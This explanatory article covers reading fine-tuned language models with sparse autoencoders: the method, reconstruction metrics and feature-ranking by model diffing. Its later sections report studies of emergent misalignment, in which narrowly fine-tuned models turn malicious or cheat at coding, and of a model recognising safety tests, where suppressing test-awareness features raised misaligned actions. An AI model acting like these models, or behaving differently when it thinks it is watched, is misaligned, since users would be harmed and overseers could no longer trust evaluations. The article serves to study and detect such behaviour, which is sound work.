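# Reading a narrowly fine-tuned model with a sparse autoencoder trained on general text

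## Sparse autoencoders and narrow fine-tuning

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a short list of features, each of which a person can try to name. Researchers usually train an SAE on a model's internal states as it processes a broad sample of text. Many then apply the SAE, unchanged, to a version of the model fine-tuned on a narrow task, and look through the features for signs of what the fine-tuning did. The reliability of the results depends partly on how the SAE works and partly on what fine-tuning does to the model.

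### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, this vector has 4,096 entries. Most of the work described below uses activations from the residual stream, a running total that each layer takes its input from and adds its output to.

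Single entries of the vector seldom mean anything on their own. The usual working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If one direction represents "this text is French", a French passage produces activations with a large component along it. A token that expresses several concepts produces a sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The assumption does not always hold. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes work in which capturing some structure requires whole subspaces or curved surfaces.

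*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how a model can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, which it calls superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, and a model can use these to represent concepts. When one concept is present, others whose directions overlap with it seem faintly present too. This interference does little harm if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most text, because they then rarely occur together. In the paper's demonstration, a tiny network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, it stored the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it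 stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

### From an activation to a list of features

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the packing. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give the standard form, here with slightly simpler symbols. An encoder turns an activation x, with n entries, into a code f with M entries, where M is much larger than n. A decoder then turns the code back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

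f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries of the code to zero. Each entry of the code belongs to one feature, and each column of D is that feature's decoder direction, the vector it contributes when it fires. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

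L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) is the sparsity penalty, which is either the sum of the code's entries (L1) or the number of entries above zero (L0), and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Three choices of σ are common. ReLU sets negative entries to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the rest, which fixes the number of active features and makes the penalty term unnecessary. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and zeroes values below it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an L1 penalty also shrinks the strength of every active feature towards zero, a bias that TopK avoids.

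In an invented example with two dimensions and three features, the decoder directions are (1, 0), labelled "Python code"; (0, 1), labelled "cooking"; and (−0.6, −0.8), labelled "French text". The encoder uses the same directions, with all offsets at zero. A token from the source code of a recipe website produces the activation (2, 0.3), whose dot products with the three directions are 2, 0.3 and −1.44. ReLU sets the negative number, which is only interference, to zero and leaves the code (2, 0.3, 0). The decoder then returns (2, 0.3), a perfect reconstruction from two features. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 or TopK with k = 1 would also remove the 0.3, giving the code (2, 0, 0), the reconstruction (2, 0) and a squared error of 0.09.

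Under an L0 penalty with λ = 0.1, the perfect version has a loss of 0.2 (no error, two features) and the sparser one has a loss of 0.19 (an error of 0.09, one feature). Training would therefore slightly favor dropping the trace of cooking, leaving it in the reconstruction error, where no feature describes it. The loss also has no term for whether a feature means something to a person. Researchers hope that sparsity will produce meaningful features, but they have to check this separately.

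### How researchers score a dictionary

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is one of three numbers that appear in nearly every study. It is the average squared reconstruction error divided by the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation. If the mean in the toy example were zero and every token resembled the recipe token, the sparser code would have an FVU of 0.09/4.09, or about 2%. Real dictionaries do much worse. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. They report that the dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, so their FVU was at most 35%.

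The number of active features per token, usually written L0, measures sparsity. L0 was below 300 in the Claude dictionaries. Google offers its Gemma 3 dictionaries with an L0 of 10–20, 30–60 or 60–150, and recommends the middle range for most tasks.

FVU counts all lost variance equally, whether or not the model uses it. Researchers therefore also replace the real activation with the reconstruction while the model runs, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Lieberum and colleagues treat this rise in prediction loss as their primary measure of fidelity. The rise is commonly compared with the rise caused by setting the activation to zero, but this can make a reconstruction look too good, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features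 on GPT-4, and it preserved 98.2% of performance by this comparison. By the measure they prefer, GPT-4 with the reconstruction swapped in predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### Where the labels come from

The features in a trained dictionary are numbered directions without names. To name a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and look for what they share. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20 passages. For one feature in their largest dictionary, these all mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. A dictionary can have thousands or millions of features, too many to name by hand, so a language model usually reads the passages and writes a short description of each feature. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's report on its own published dictionaries,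 describes this procedure as standard practice.

A feature looks clearest in its top passages. Templeton and colleagues had a model grade how well about 1,000 activations per feature matched the proposed label. Strong activations matched well and weak ones less so; the bridge feature also fired weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature fires whenever its supposed concept is present. A label can also be too broad without anyone noticing. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every use of "stop" received a high automatic score.

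Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature description as a hypothesis. They consider a label weakly supported if it is based only on selected top-activating passages. They also want it to predict correctly when the feature activates on unseen text, including near misses where it should not. A label describes how a feature behaved in one model on one body of text, so it may not hold for another model, such as a fine-tuned one, or for other text.

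### Narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a model already trained on a very large and varied body of text. It is narrow when the new material covers a small range of tasks, facts or behaviours, unlike the broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. Much narrow fine-tuning is done for routine engineering purposes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project write-up from an AI safety course, examines two publicly available models, a version of Gemma-2b tuned on Python code and a version of Mistral-7B tuned on mathematics problems. The project applies existing sparse autoencoders to both, with 16,384 and 65,536 features, trained on the original models.

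Researchers also build model organisms, which are models narrowly fine-tuned to have a known oddity, so that they can test detection methods on them. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built a set based on the party game Taboo. They trained 20 copies of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about its own secret word without saying it. The training data were short conversations, written by another model, in which the user never guesses correctly, so the word never appears and each copy has to infer it from the hints. They then examined the copies with an off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features. In the copy whose word was "smile", a feature corresponding to that word fired strongly on many tokens of a reply that never contained it.

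### Why people reuse a generic dictionary

The obvious alternative is to train a new dictionary on the fine-tuned model, and the main argument against it is the computing power and storage required. The Gemma Scope suite contains more than 400 dictionaries, each trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues report that the suite used over 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3, with about 20 pebibytes of activations saved to disk. The suite's successor covers every size of Gemma 3 and took about 110 petabytes of storage, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). No single user needs a whole suite, but even one dictionary takes billions of tokens to train, while a Taboo copy took a light training run that adjusted only small add-on matrices.

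The published suites are also free to download, and users can browse the features of Gemma Scope 2 on Neuronpedia, a public website. Most of these dictionaries describe models before any fine-tuning. *Qwen-Scope*, for instance, covers seven models, six of them base models, and its dictionaries were trained on text from Qwen's pretraining data. A generic dictionary is one that, like these, was trained on broad text without regard to the narrow fine-tuning under study.

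Reusing a dictionary avoids training a new one and also makes it easier to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. Feature 9,000 is the same dictionary entry in both readings, so any label already attached to it still applies. A newly trained dictionary has its own numbering and may divide the same concepts differently, so someone would have to match the two lists of features before comparing anything. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by training the base-model dictionaries further on chat data, partly so that users could compare the base and chat versions directly.

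### Two shifts at once

Reading a fine-tuned model with a generic dictionary departs from the conditions in which the dictionary worked well. One difference is model shift: the weights have changed, so the same text produces different activations. This happens even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 model organisms with their originals on the first five tokens of ordinary, unrelated text, and finds that the average difference in activations points to the topic of the training. Some of this effect may be peculiar to model organisms, since mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of it. Model shift can also include more than one round of training. The Python version of Gemma-2b was derived from the chat model, but the dictionary used to read it was trained on the base model, so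 the shift includes both chat training and code training.

The text being studied also differs from the dictionary's training data. Researchers will test the Python model on Python and a Taboo model on rounds of the game, and neither resembles a broad sample of web text. A dictionary can do badly on such material even if the model has not been fine-tuned. Published scores reveal little about this problem because Lieberum and colleagues, like most makers of dictionaries, measured theirs mainly on the same kind of text they had trained on.

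The text shift and the model shift are easy to confuse, because running the fine-tuned model on the specialised text introduces both. Separating them takes four measurements. The original model on general text gives the baseline, the original model on specialised text shows the text shift, and the fine-tuned model on general text shows the model shift. The fourth measurement, the fine-tuned model on specialised text, is hard to interpret without the other three. When the text is the fine-tuned model's own output, as in the Taboo work, a fair comparison requires the original model to read the same transcript.

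*Qwen-Scope* describes the features of a dictionary as a "candidate vocabulary" for a model's internal state. It is unclear whether a fixed vocabulary can describe something the model learned after the dictionary was trained. The Taboo secret was an easy case because the dictionary already had a feature for "smile". Other fine-tuning teaches the model something new. For example, one of the model organisms in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* learned false facts about baking cakes. Suppose that this kind of training moved the recipe token in the toy example from (2, 0.3) to (2, 1.2). The code would become (2, 1.2, 0), and the reconstruction, imperfect before, would be perfect. The newly active feature would be labelled "cooking", which is the right subject but doesn't indicate that the model has learned anything false. In a real model, with thousands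 of dimensions and perhaps fifty active features per token, the new material might equally end up in the reconstruction error, where it would have no label.

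## How well an unchanged dictionary reconstructs a fine-tuned model

Researchers usually check a reused dictionary with a transfer test. They freeze the dictionary, run the fine-tuned model on text, and measure how well the dictionary reconstructs the model's activations. They usually report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the number of active features per token, and the rise in prediction loss.

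These scores should be compared with two baselines. The same dictionary's score on the original model shows how much worse it does after fine-tuning. The score of a new dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model shows how much retraining would help. The two results can differ. If the test text is difficult for any dictionary of that size, the unchanged dictionary will do worse than it did on the original model, but training a new one will help little.

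### Base dictionaries on chat models

Most of the early evidence, from 2024, comes from chat models. One group of researchers studied the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. For each pair, they trained one dictionary on the base model and another on the chat model, both at a middle layer and on the same general text. They then applied each dictionary to the other model in the pair.

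Mistral-7B's chat model predicted text about equally well with reconstructions from the base dictionary and the chat dictionary, although the base dictionary used more features per token. The result for Qwen was similar. The researchers also tested Mistral on about 50 chat instructions and the model's replies. Both dictionaries did worse there than on general text, but the base dictionary still did about as well as the chat one.

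The swap failed on Gemma, whose base and chat versions have unusually different weights. In every pair, the swapped dictionaries also failed on activations with very large norms (lengths), which occurred on less than 1% of tokens. Many came from the special token that marks the start of a text, and in the chat version of Mistral nearly half came from line breaks. Errors on these tokens disrupted the model's later computation, so the researchers excluded the tokens from the main comparison. The good results for Mistral and Qwen therefore describe only the remaining tokens. A short round of further training on chat activations fixed the large-norm failures for Mistral's dictionary.

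Google ran a similar test on its Gemma Scope dictionaries, using 1,024 replies written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Dictionaries trained on the base model raised prediction loss by almost as little as those trained on the chat model, but the gap was wider when measured by FVU. Google's researchers speculated that fine-tuning mostly re-weights existing features and adds some new, chat-specific ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. If they are right, a dictionary could lack those new features and still score almost perfectly on prediction loss.

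Prediction loss has another weakness on chat data. When Google's researchers applied base dictionaries to the users' prompts instead of the replies, the reconstruction sometimes improved the model's predictions. Chat training doesn't reward a model for predicting what the user will say, so the model may predict those words badly. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, one dictionary raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model but by only 0.090 in the chat model on chat conversations. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the dictionary suits the chat model better, since predictions on the chat data may be less sensitive to small errors.

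### Models tuned for mathematics and code

Chat training is broad. The closest early test of narrow fine-tuning is the course project on the mathematics version of Mistral-7B and the Python version of Gemma-2b. It ran each original dictionary on the base model and then on the tuned one, with these results:

| Model | Active features per token | Rise in prediction loss | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 83 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
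| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 90 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2b | 54 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2b, Python | 85 | 4.21 | 11.27 |

For Mistral, FVU rose by ten percentage points, but the effect on prediction barely changed. For Gemma, FVU reached 11.27, which means the dictionary's reconstruction was far worse than guessing the mean activation. Almost half of the dictionary's features never fired on the sample of text in the base model, but nearly all of them fired in the Python model. About a tenth of the sampled features still fired in a similar pattern in the two models, with a correlation above 0.8, though the researchers thought this might be noise.

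Python training doesn't explain the breakdown, because the base dictionary had already failed on the chat model from which the Python model was derived. The project tested each dictionary on general text from its own training data, so the table measures only the effect of changing the model. It doesn't show how the dictionaries would do on mathematics problems or Python code, where the effects of the fine-tuning should be easiest to see.

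### Separating the text from the model

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured the effect of changing the text separately from the effect of changing the model. They used six models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. On the base version of each, they trained dictionaries of 65,536 features at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the model's depth. They computed the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) for the base model on general text and on chat conversations, and for the chat model on chat conversations.

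Switching from general text to chat text added about 5 percentage points to the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and then switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3. The change of text therefore accounted for roughly two-thirds of the increase.

Dictionaries trained on the chat models had an FVU about 9 points lower than the base dictionaries. This gap also mixes the two shifts, because the new dictionaries were trained on chat text as well as on the chat models. It may understate how much a purpose-built dictionary could improve reconstruction, since Galichin and colleagues trained the new dictionaries on 0.5 billion tokens and the base dictionaries on 2 billion.

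They didn't measure the chat model on general text, so their results can't show whether the loss in reconstruction quality from changing the model depends on the input text. This could matter a lot for narrow fine-tuning, because a model trained to behave oddly on one topic may differ from the original mainly when that topic comes up.

### What predicts failure

The best-supported predictor of reconstruction quality is how far fine-tuning moves the activations. In the course project, the average cosine similarity between original and fine-tuned activations (1 means they point the same way) was 0.96 for the mathematics version of Mistral and 0.67 for the Python version of Gemma. Researchers can compute this similarity before using a dictionary.

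Two models are too few to establish a rule, but an experiment on images supports the same conclusion, and its cases differ from each other in fewer ways. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and applied it unchanged to versions of CLIP fine-tuned to classify images. One version was fine-tuned in the ordinary way, another was made by averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, and a third was trained with a penalty for moving its activations away from the original's. The similarity score in the table is centred kernel alignment, which compares the overall geometry of two sets of activations.

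| Version of CLIP | Similarity to original | FVU | Share of original features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Averaged weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Penalty on movement | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

FVU rises as similarity falls, but it can stay almost the same despite the kind of change that people use dictionaries to find. With the penalty (bottom row), the dictionary reconstructed the fine-tuned model almost as well as the original model, even though a third of the original features had dropped out.

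The layer also matters, and problems seem to be concentrated at the last one. *Llama Scope* tested dictionaries trained on the base model at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B's chat version and found no significant degradation except at the last. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, found the same pattern in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. They trained matching dictionaries on its base and instruction-tuned versions and inserted both into the tuned model. The dictionaries were nearly interchangeable at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23. At layer 27, the last, the base dictionary damaged predictions more than the tuned one, and the difference grew when the model was replying to instructions.

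The dictionary is most likely to fail in the last layers, probably because the changes made by each fine-tuned layer accumulate in the residual stream and the last layers are closest to the output that the training adjusts. If fine-tuning leaves the early layers unchanged, their activations on a given text are identical to the original model's, so the dictionary reconstructs them equally well. Galichin and colleagues tested layers only up to three-quarters of the way through each model, so their averages provide little evidence about the last layers.

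Tokens with unusually large norms raise FVU out of proportion to their number, because FVU uses squared errors. If a dictionary makes the same relative error on two tokens, and one has ten times the norm of the other, the larger one contributes a hundred times as much to the total error. Two studies of the same model can therefore report very different scores if only one filters these tokens out. Fine-tuning can also change which tokens have large norms. In Mistral-7B, line breaks made up 26% of the large-norm tokens in the base version and 46% in the chat version.

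The text can make reconstruction worse even when fine-tuning has hardly changed the weights. When Google tested its original Gemma Scope dictionaries on different parts of a large text collection, they did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, perhaps because they were trained mostly on English text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that dictionaries trained only on medical text explain more variance and preserve more of the model's predictive ability than those trained on broad text.

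In the six-model study, Qwen2.5 was the exception, with very little degradation in any condition. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data, which would already make chat text familiar to them. This is plausible, but another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5's activations can make almost any dictionary appear to reconstruct them well.

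### What a good score establishes

Many language models produce extremely large values in a few entries of the activation, on a few tokens. These values carry little information about the text but account for most of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that between 70% and 99.9% of all variance lay along a single direction in the middle layers of the models examined. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs everything else poorly.

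If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, and the dictionary reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then the FVU for the remaining variance is approximately:

FVU outside the dominant direction ≈ reported FVU / (1 − w)

Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Dropping the first token of each text, a common precaution, cut that direction's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. If tokens with large values along this direction remained in a transfer test on Qwen, they could keep the dictionary's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) steady even if it had become much worse at reconstructing ordinary content.

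For the original Gemma Scope, the FVU outside the dominant direction is almost equal to the reported FVU. For Gemma Scope 2, it is typically about twice the reported figure. For Qwen-Scope, it is about 99 times the reported figure, but removing the 0.8% of tokens with extreme norms, as Qwen's team did in training, brings it down to nearly the reported figure.

Even with the dominant direction removed, the reconstruction score is still an average over everything else. Most of what a language model represents concerns grammar, topic, formatting and other content that narrow fine-tuning hardly touches. A dictionary that reconstructs this content well can miss the one thing that fine-tuning added and still get almost the same score. The average is even less informative on general text, where the trained behaviour may never come up. The dictionary should score well there on a lightly fine-tuned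 model simply because the model still computes nearly the same activations as the original.

Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee good features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained dictionaries with ones whose decoder directions were random and frozen throughout training. The best frozen dictionary explained 43% of the variance, against 81% for the fully trained one. But on a test of how well a single feature could pick out a known concept, frozen dictionaries scored as high as 0.71, against 0.77 for trained ones. Frozen dictionaries also preserved the model's predictions about as well as trained ones when their reconstructions replaced the real activations. A small rise in prediction loss is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts.

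A dictionary with a worse reconstruction score may be more useful. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries trained on fine-tuned models with dictionaries from the base model. On average, the fine-tuned models' dictionaries had lower reconstruction error and used fewer features, but the base model's dictionaries were far better at detecting machine-written text.

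*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a Qwen-Scope dictionary, made for the last layer's output in the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, to read the instruction-tuned version. In an early check that mistakenly used activations from four layers earlier, the dictionary explained 82% of the variance. On the correct layer, it explained only 50%. As evidence for the features, the paper relies instead on an intervention that flipped the outcome in all 30 cases tested.

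A transfer test can still rule out a dictionary. If the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is above 1, as in the Python version of Gemma, researchers have little reason to trust what the features seem to show. A good score is more informative if researchers compute it on the tokens where the new behaviour appears and compare it with the original model's score on the same tokens. Even then, a dictionary may reconstruct something new from its existing features, for example by using a "cooking" feature to represent a false belief about baking.

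## Ranking features by how much fine-tuning changed them

A reconstruction score describes the dictionary as a whole. To learn what fine-tuning did, researchers compare the two checkpoints feature by feature, usually ranking the features by how much more strongly they fire after fine-tuning. This is a form of model diffing, which means comparing two models' internals to find what training changed.

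### The algorithm

The procedure needs the original model, the fine-tuned model, one dictionary for both and a set of prompts. It has five steps:

1. Run both models on the same prompts and pass their activations through the dictionary.
2. Average each feature's strength over all the tokens, separately for each model. A feature that doesn't fire on a token counts as zero there.
3. Subtract the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's, and rank the features by the difference.
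4. Steer with the features near the top, which means adding or subtracting a feature's decoder direction while the model runs, and measure how the model's behaviour changes.
5. Interpret the features that have a causal effect, for example by reading the passages on which they fire most strongly.

If fᵢ(t) is the strength of feature i on token t in the original model, fᵢ′(t) is its strength in the fine-tuned model, and there are N tokens, then the difference in step 3 is:

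Δᵢ = (1/N) Σₜ [fᵢ′(t) − fᵢ(t)]

This average depends on both how often and how strongly a feature fires. Suppose a feature for villains' speech fires on one token in ten at strength 1 before fine-tuning, and on three in ten at strength 2 afterwards. Its average rises from 0.1 to 0.6, so Δ is 0.5. A feature that became stronger by 0.5 on every token would get the same score. If the villain feature changed this way on only ten tokens in a set of 1,000 and stayed the same on the rest, Δ would be 0.005, and the feature could fall far down the ranking.

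To steer with feature i, researchers add αsdᵢ to each activation x at a given layer, where dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction scaled to length one, s is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the steering strength. A negative α subtracts the feature.

In an invented example, someone has fine-tuned a chat model on bad car-repair advice. The model now gives malicious replies to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, which the original model never did. The dictionary has four features:

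| Feature | Average before | Average after | Change | Malicious replies: original model, feature added | Malicious replies: fine-tuned model, feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered lists | 1.2 | 2.1 | +0.9 | 0% | 20% |
| Villains' speech | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.5 | 35% | 3% |
| Car repair | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0% | 19% |
| Polite caution | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | not tested | not tested |

The "numbered lists" feature ranks first, perhaps because the training answers were full of lists, but steering with it does not change the behaviour. Adding the "villains' speech" feature is enough to make the original model malicious, and subtracting it removes most of the malice from the fine-tuned model. The feature for polite caution became weaker, which might also contribute to the behaviour, but a search limited to features that became stronger would not test it.

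### OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment

The best-known use of this algorithm is in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training on material such as bad advice or insecure code. For example, the OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

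The study fine-tuned models on insecure code and on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and mathematics, with 6,000 examples in each dataset. Matching datasets of correct answers served as controls. To measure misalignment, the researchers gave each model 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the replies and counted as misaligned those that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical actions. The incorrect datasets all produced misalignment and the correct ones did not.

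The dictionary had 2.1 million features, 64 of them active on each token. The researchers trained it on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, using activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, before any chat training or narrow fine-tuning. But the ranking compared two chat models, GPT-4o before and after the narrow fine-tuning, so any distortion that chat training caused equally in both would cancel out in the subtraction.

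To get one consistent ranking, Wang and colleagues averaged each feature's increase over nine misaligned models, though they report that a single misaligned model is enough to identify the most relevant features. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases, about one in 2,100, and added each to the original GPT-4o at a strength of 0.4. They retested the 40 that produced the most misalignment, using 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For each feature, they used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of replies were incoherent, since strong steering can make any model's output incoherent. They selected the ten with the strongest effect. Subtracting these features also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

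The feature with the strongest effect ranked tenth by increase. The researchers called it "toxic persona" because it fires most strongly on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Several others in the final ten concern sarcasm or satire. The nine features with larger increases than "toxic persona" all dropped out during steering, and the rest of the final ten ranked between 31 and 573. Reading only the labels of the ten features that increased most would therefore have turned up just one of the final ten.

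The misaligned models also differed in which features fine-tuning raised. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to raise the features for satire and for sarcasm in fiction, while training on subtly wrong advice raised one for understatement. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd answers, which is consistent with their features. But none of the ten features, when used alone for steering, reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

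### A signal before the behavioural test

The change in the "toxic persona" feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. For the top features, even the average over a single prompt was enough to tell the two groups apart, though the 44 evaluation prompts worked better than ordinary instructions. Because the researchers had chosen the features using many of the same models, these results don't establish how well the features would classify models from a new kind of training.

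The mixture experiments are a stronger test of practical value. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared in the behavioural test when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. The "toxic persona" feature rose substantially with 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. However, spotting this early signal required knowing which of 2.1 million features to watch, which the researchers had learned from models that were already badly misaligned.

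The feature also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of cheating in coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but did worse than its control on tests of deception and sabotage. By contrast, some models trained on human-written answers gave misaligned replies even though the feature was not very active. Most of those replies came from models that had also become incoherent, and the researchers think a different process was responsible. A low reading on this feature is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

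### How the prompts limit what a ranking can find

The main experiment started with prompts known to bring out the misbehaviour. Someone looking for an unknown problem wouldn't have such prompts, so Wang and colleagues also ranked features using the fine-tuning data alone. They took 100 random examples from each of nine bad datasets, measured the change in every feature, and averaged the results. The table compares the two rankings for the ten features from the main experiment.

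| Feature | Rank on evaluation prompts | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm/satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

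The four features with the strongest steering effects stayed in the top 100, so someone who patiently read the labels might have noticed them without testing for misalignment. This is the study's best evidence that the method could find an unknown problem, but it covers only the ranking step. The researchers didn't test whether anyone could pick the causal features out of the list without knowing what behaviour to measure. They also averaged over nine misaligned models, whereas an auditor may have only one and may lack its training data.

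A feature that fires on none of the chosen prompts in either model has a Δ of zero, however much its activation changed on other prompts. The top-ranked features for the same pair of models can therefore depend on which prompts are used. For the model trained to cheat at coding, OpenAI's researchers ranked features on prompts from the deception and sabotage tests. They then used steering to identify a feature for deception and another for descriptions of crimes, neither of which was among the original ten.

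Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a safety report from September 2025, shows the effect of the prompts even more clearly. It compares the final model with an early checkpoint from post-training, the broad training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The features hardly changed on documents like those used in pretraining. They changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but the biggest increases were mostly in features for formatting, such as the colon after "Human:". Several features for factual explanation increased on a test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the ten features that increased most included ones for fake or suspicious content, machine-generated text and fiction.

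### Comparing checkpoints in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic used these rankings to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests as artificial. The researchers trained the dictionary on a checkpoint from post-training and confirmed that its reconstruction error and number of active features stayed stable on other checkpoints. For one set of tempting scenarios, they measured features on the prompts alone, so the increases there couldn't simply reflect the model reading its own remarks about being in a test.

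They then subtracted these features, along with other directions related to test awareness, while the model worked through 100 scenarios. Without steering, Claude took no misaligned actions. Subtracting the most effective directions raised the rate to 8–9%, while others raised it less or not at all. Subtracting ten random features of the same size produced no misaligned actions, so the increase probably wasn't something any strong disturbance would cause. On a different test, about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero under every intervention.

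During training, Claude had been remarking more often that it seemed to be in a test, and the ranking supported the concern this raised. It turned up no features for deception or secrecy, but Anthropic cautions that this doesn't rule them out.

In 2026, Anthropic's published work focused more on particular episodes of bad behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, Anthropic monitored activations during reinforcement learning (training by reward) and analysed cases of overly aggressive action. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the model's system card, Anthropic's researchers found causally important features using gradient attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. Der, Kamath and Thompson write in *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers typically find transcripts with concerning behaviour first,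 then identify the important features in them.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) departs further from the ranking method. Its section on model internals uses a natural language autoencoder rather than a dictionary of features. The autoencoder turns an activation into a written description. Researchers applied it mostly to transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, using activations from a single early checkpoint. This can help explain a known incident, but it doesn't compare checkpoints and is unlikely to reveal a change that never produces a suspicious transcript.

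### Four open models

OpenAI's results come from one family of models and one dictionary. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues applied a similar method to four open models with public dictionaries. They trained each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, using 5,400 examples per subject.

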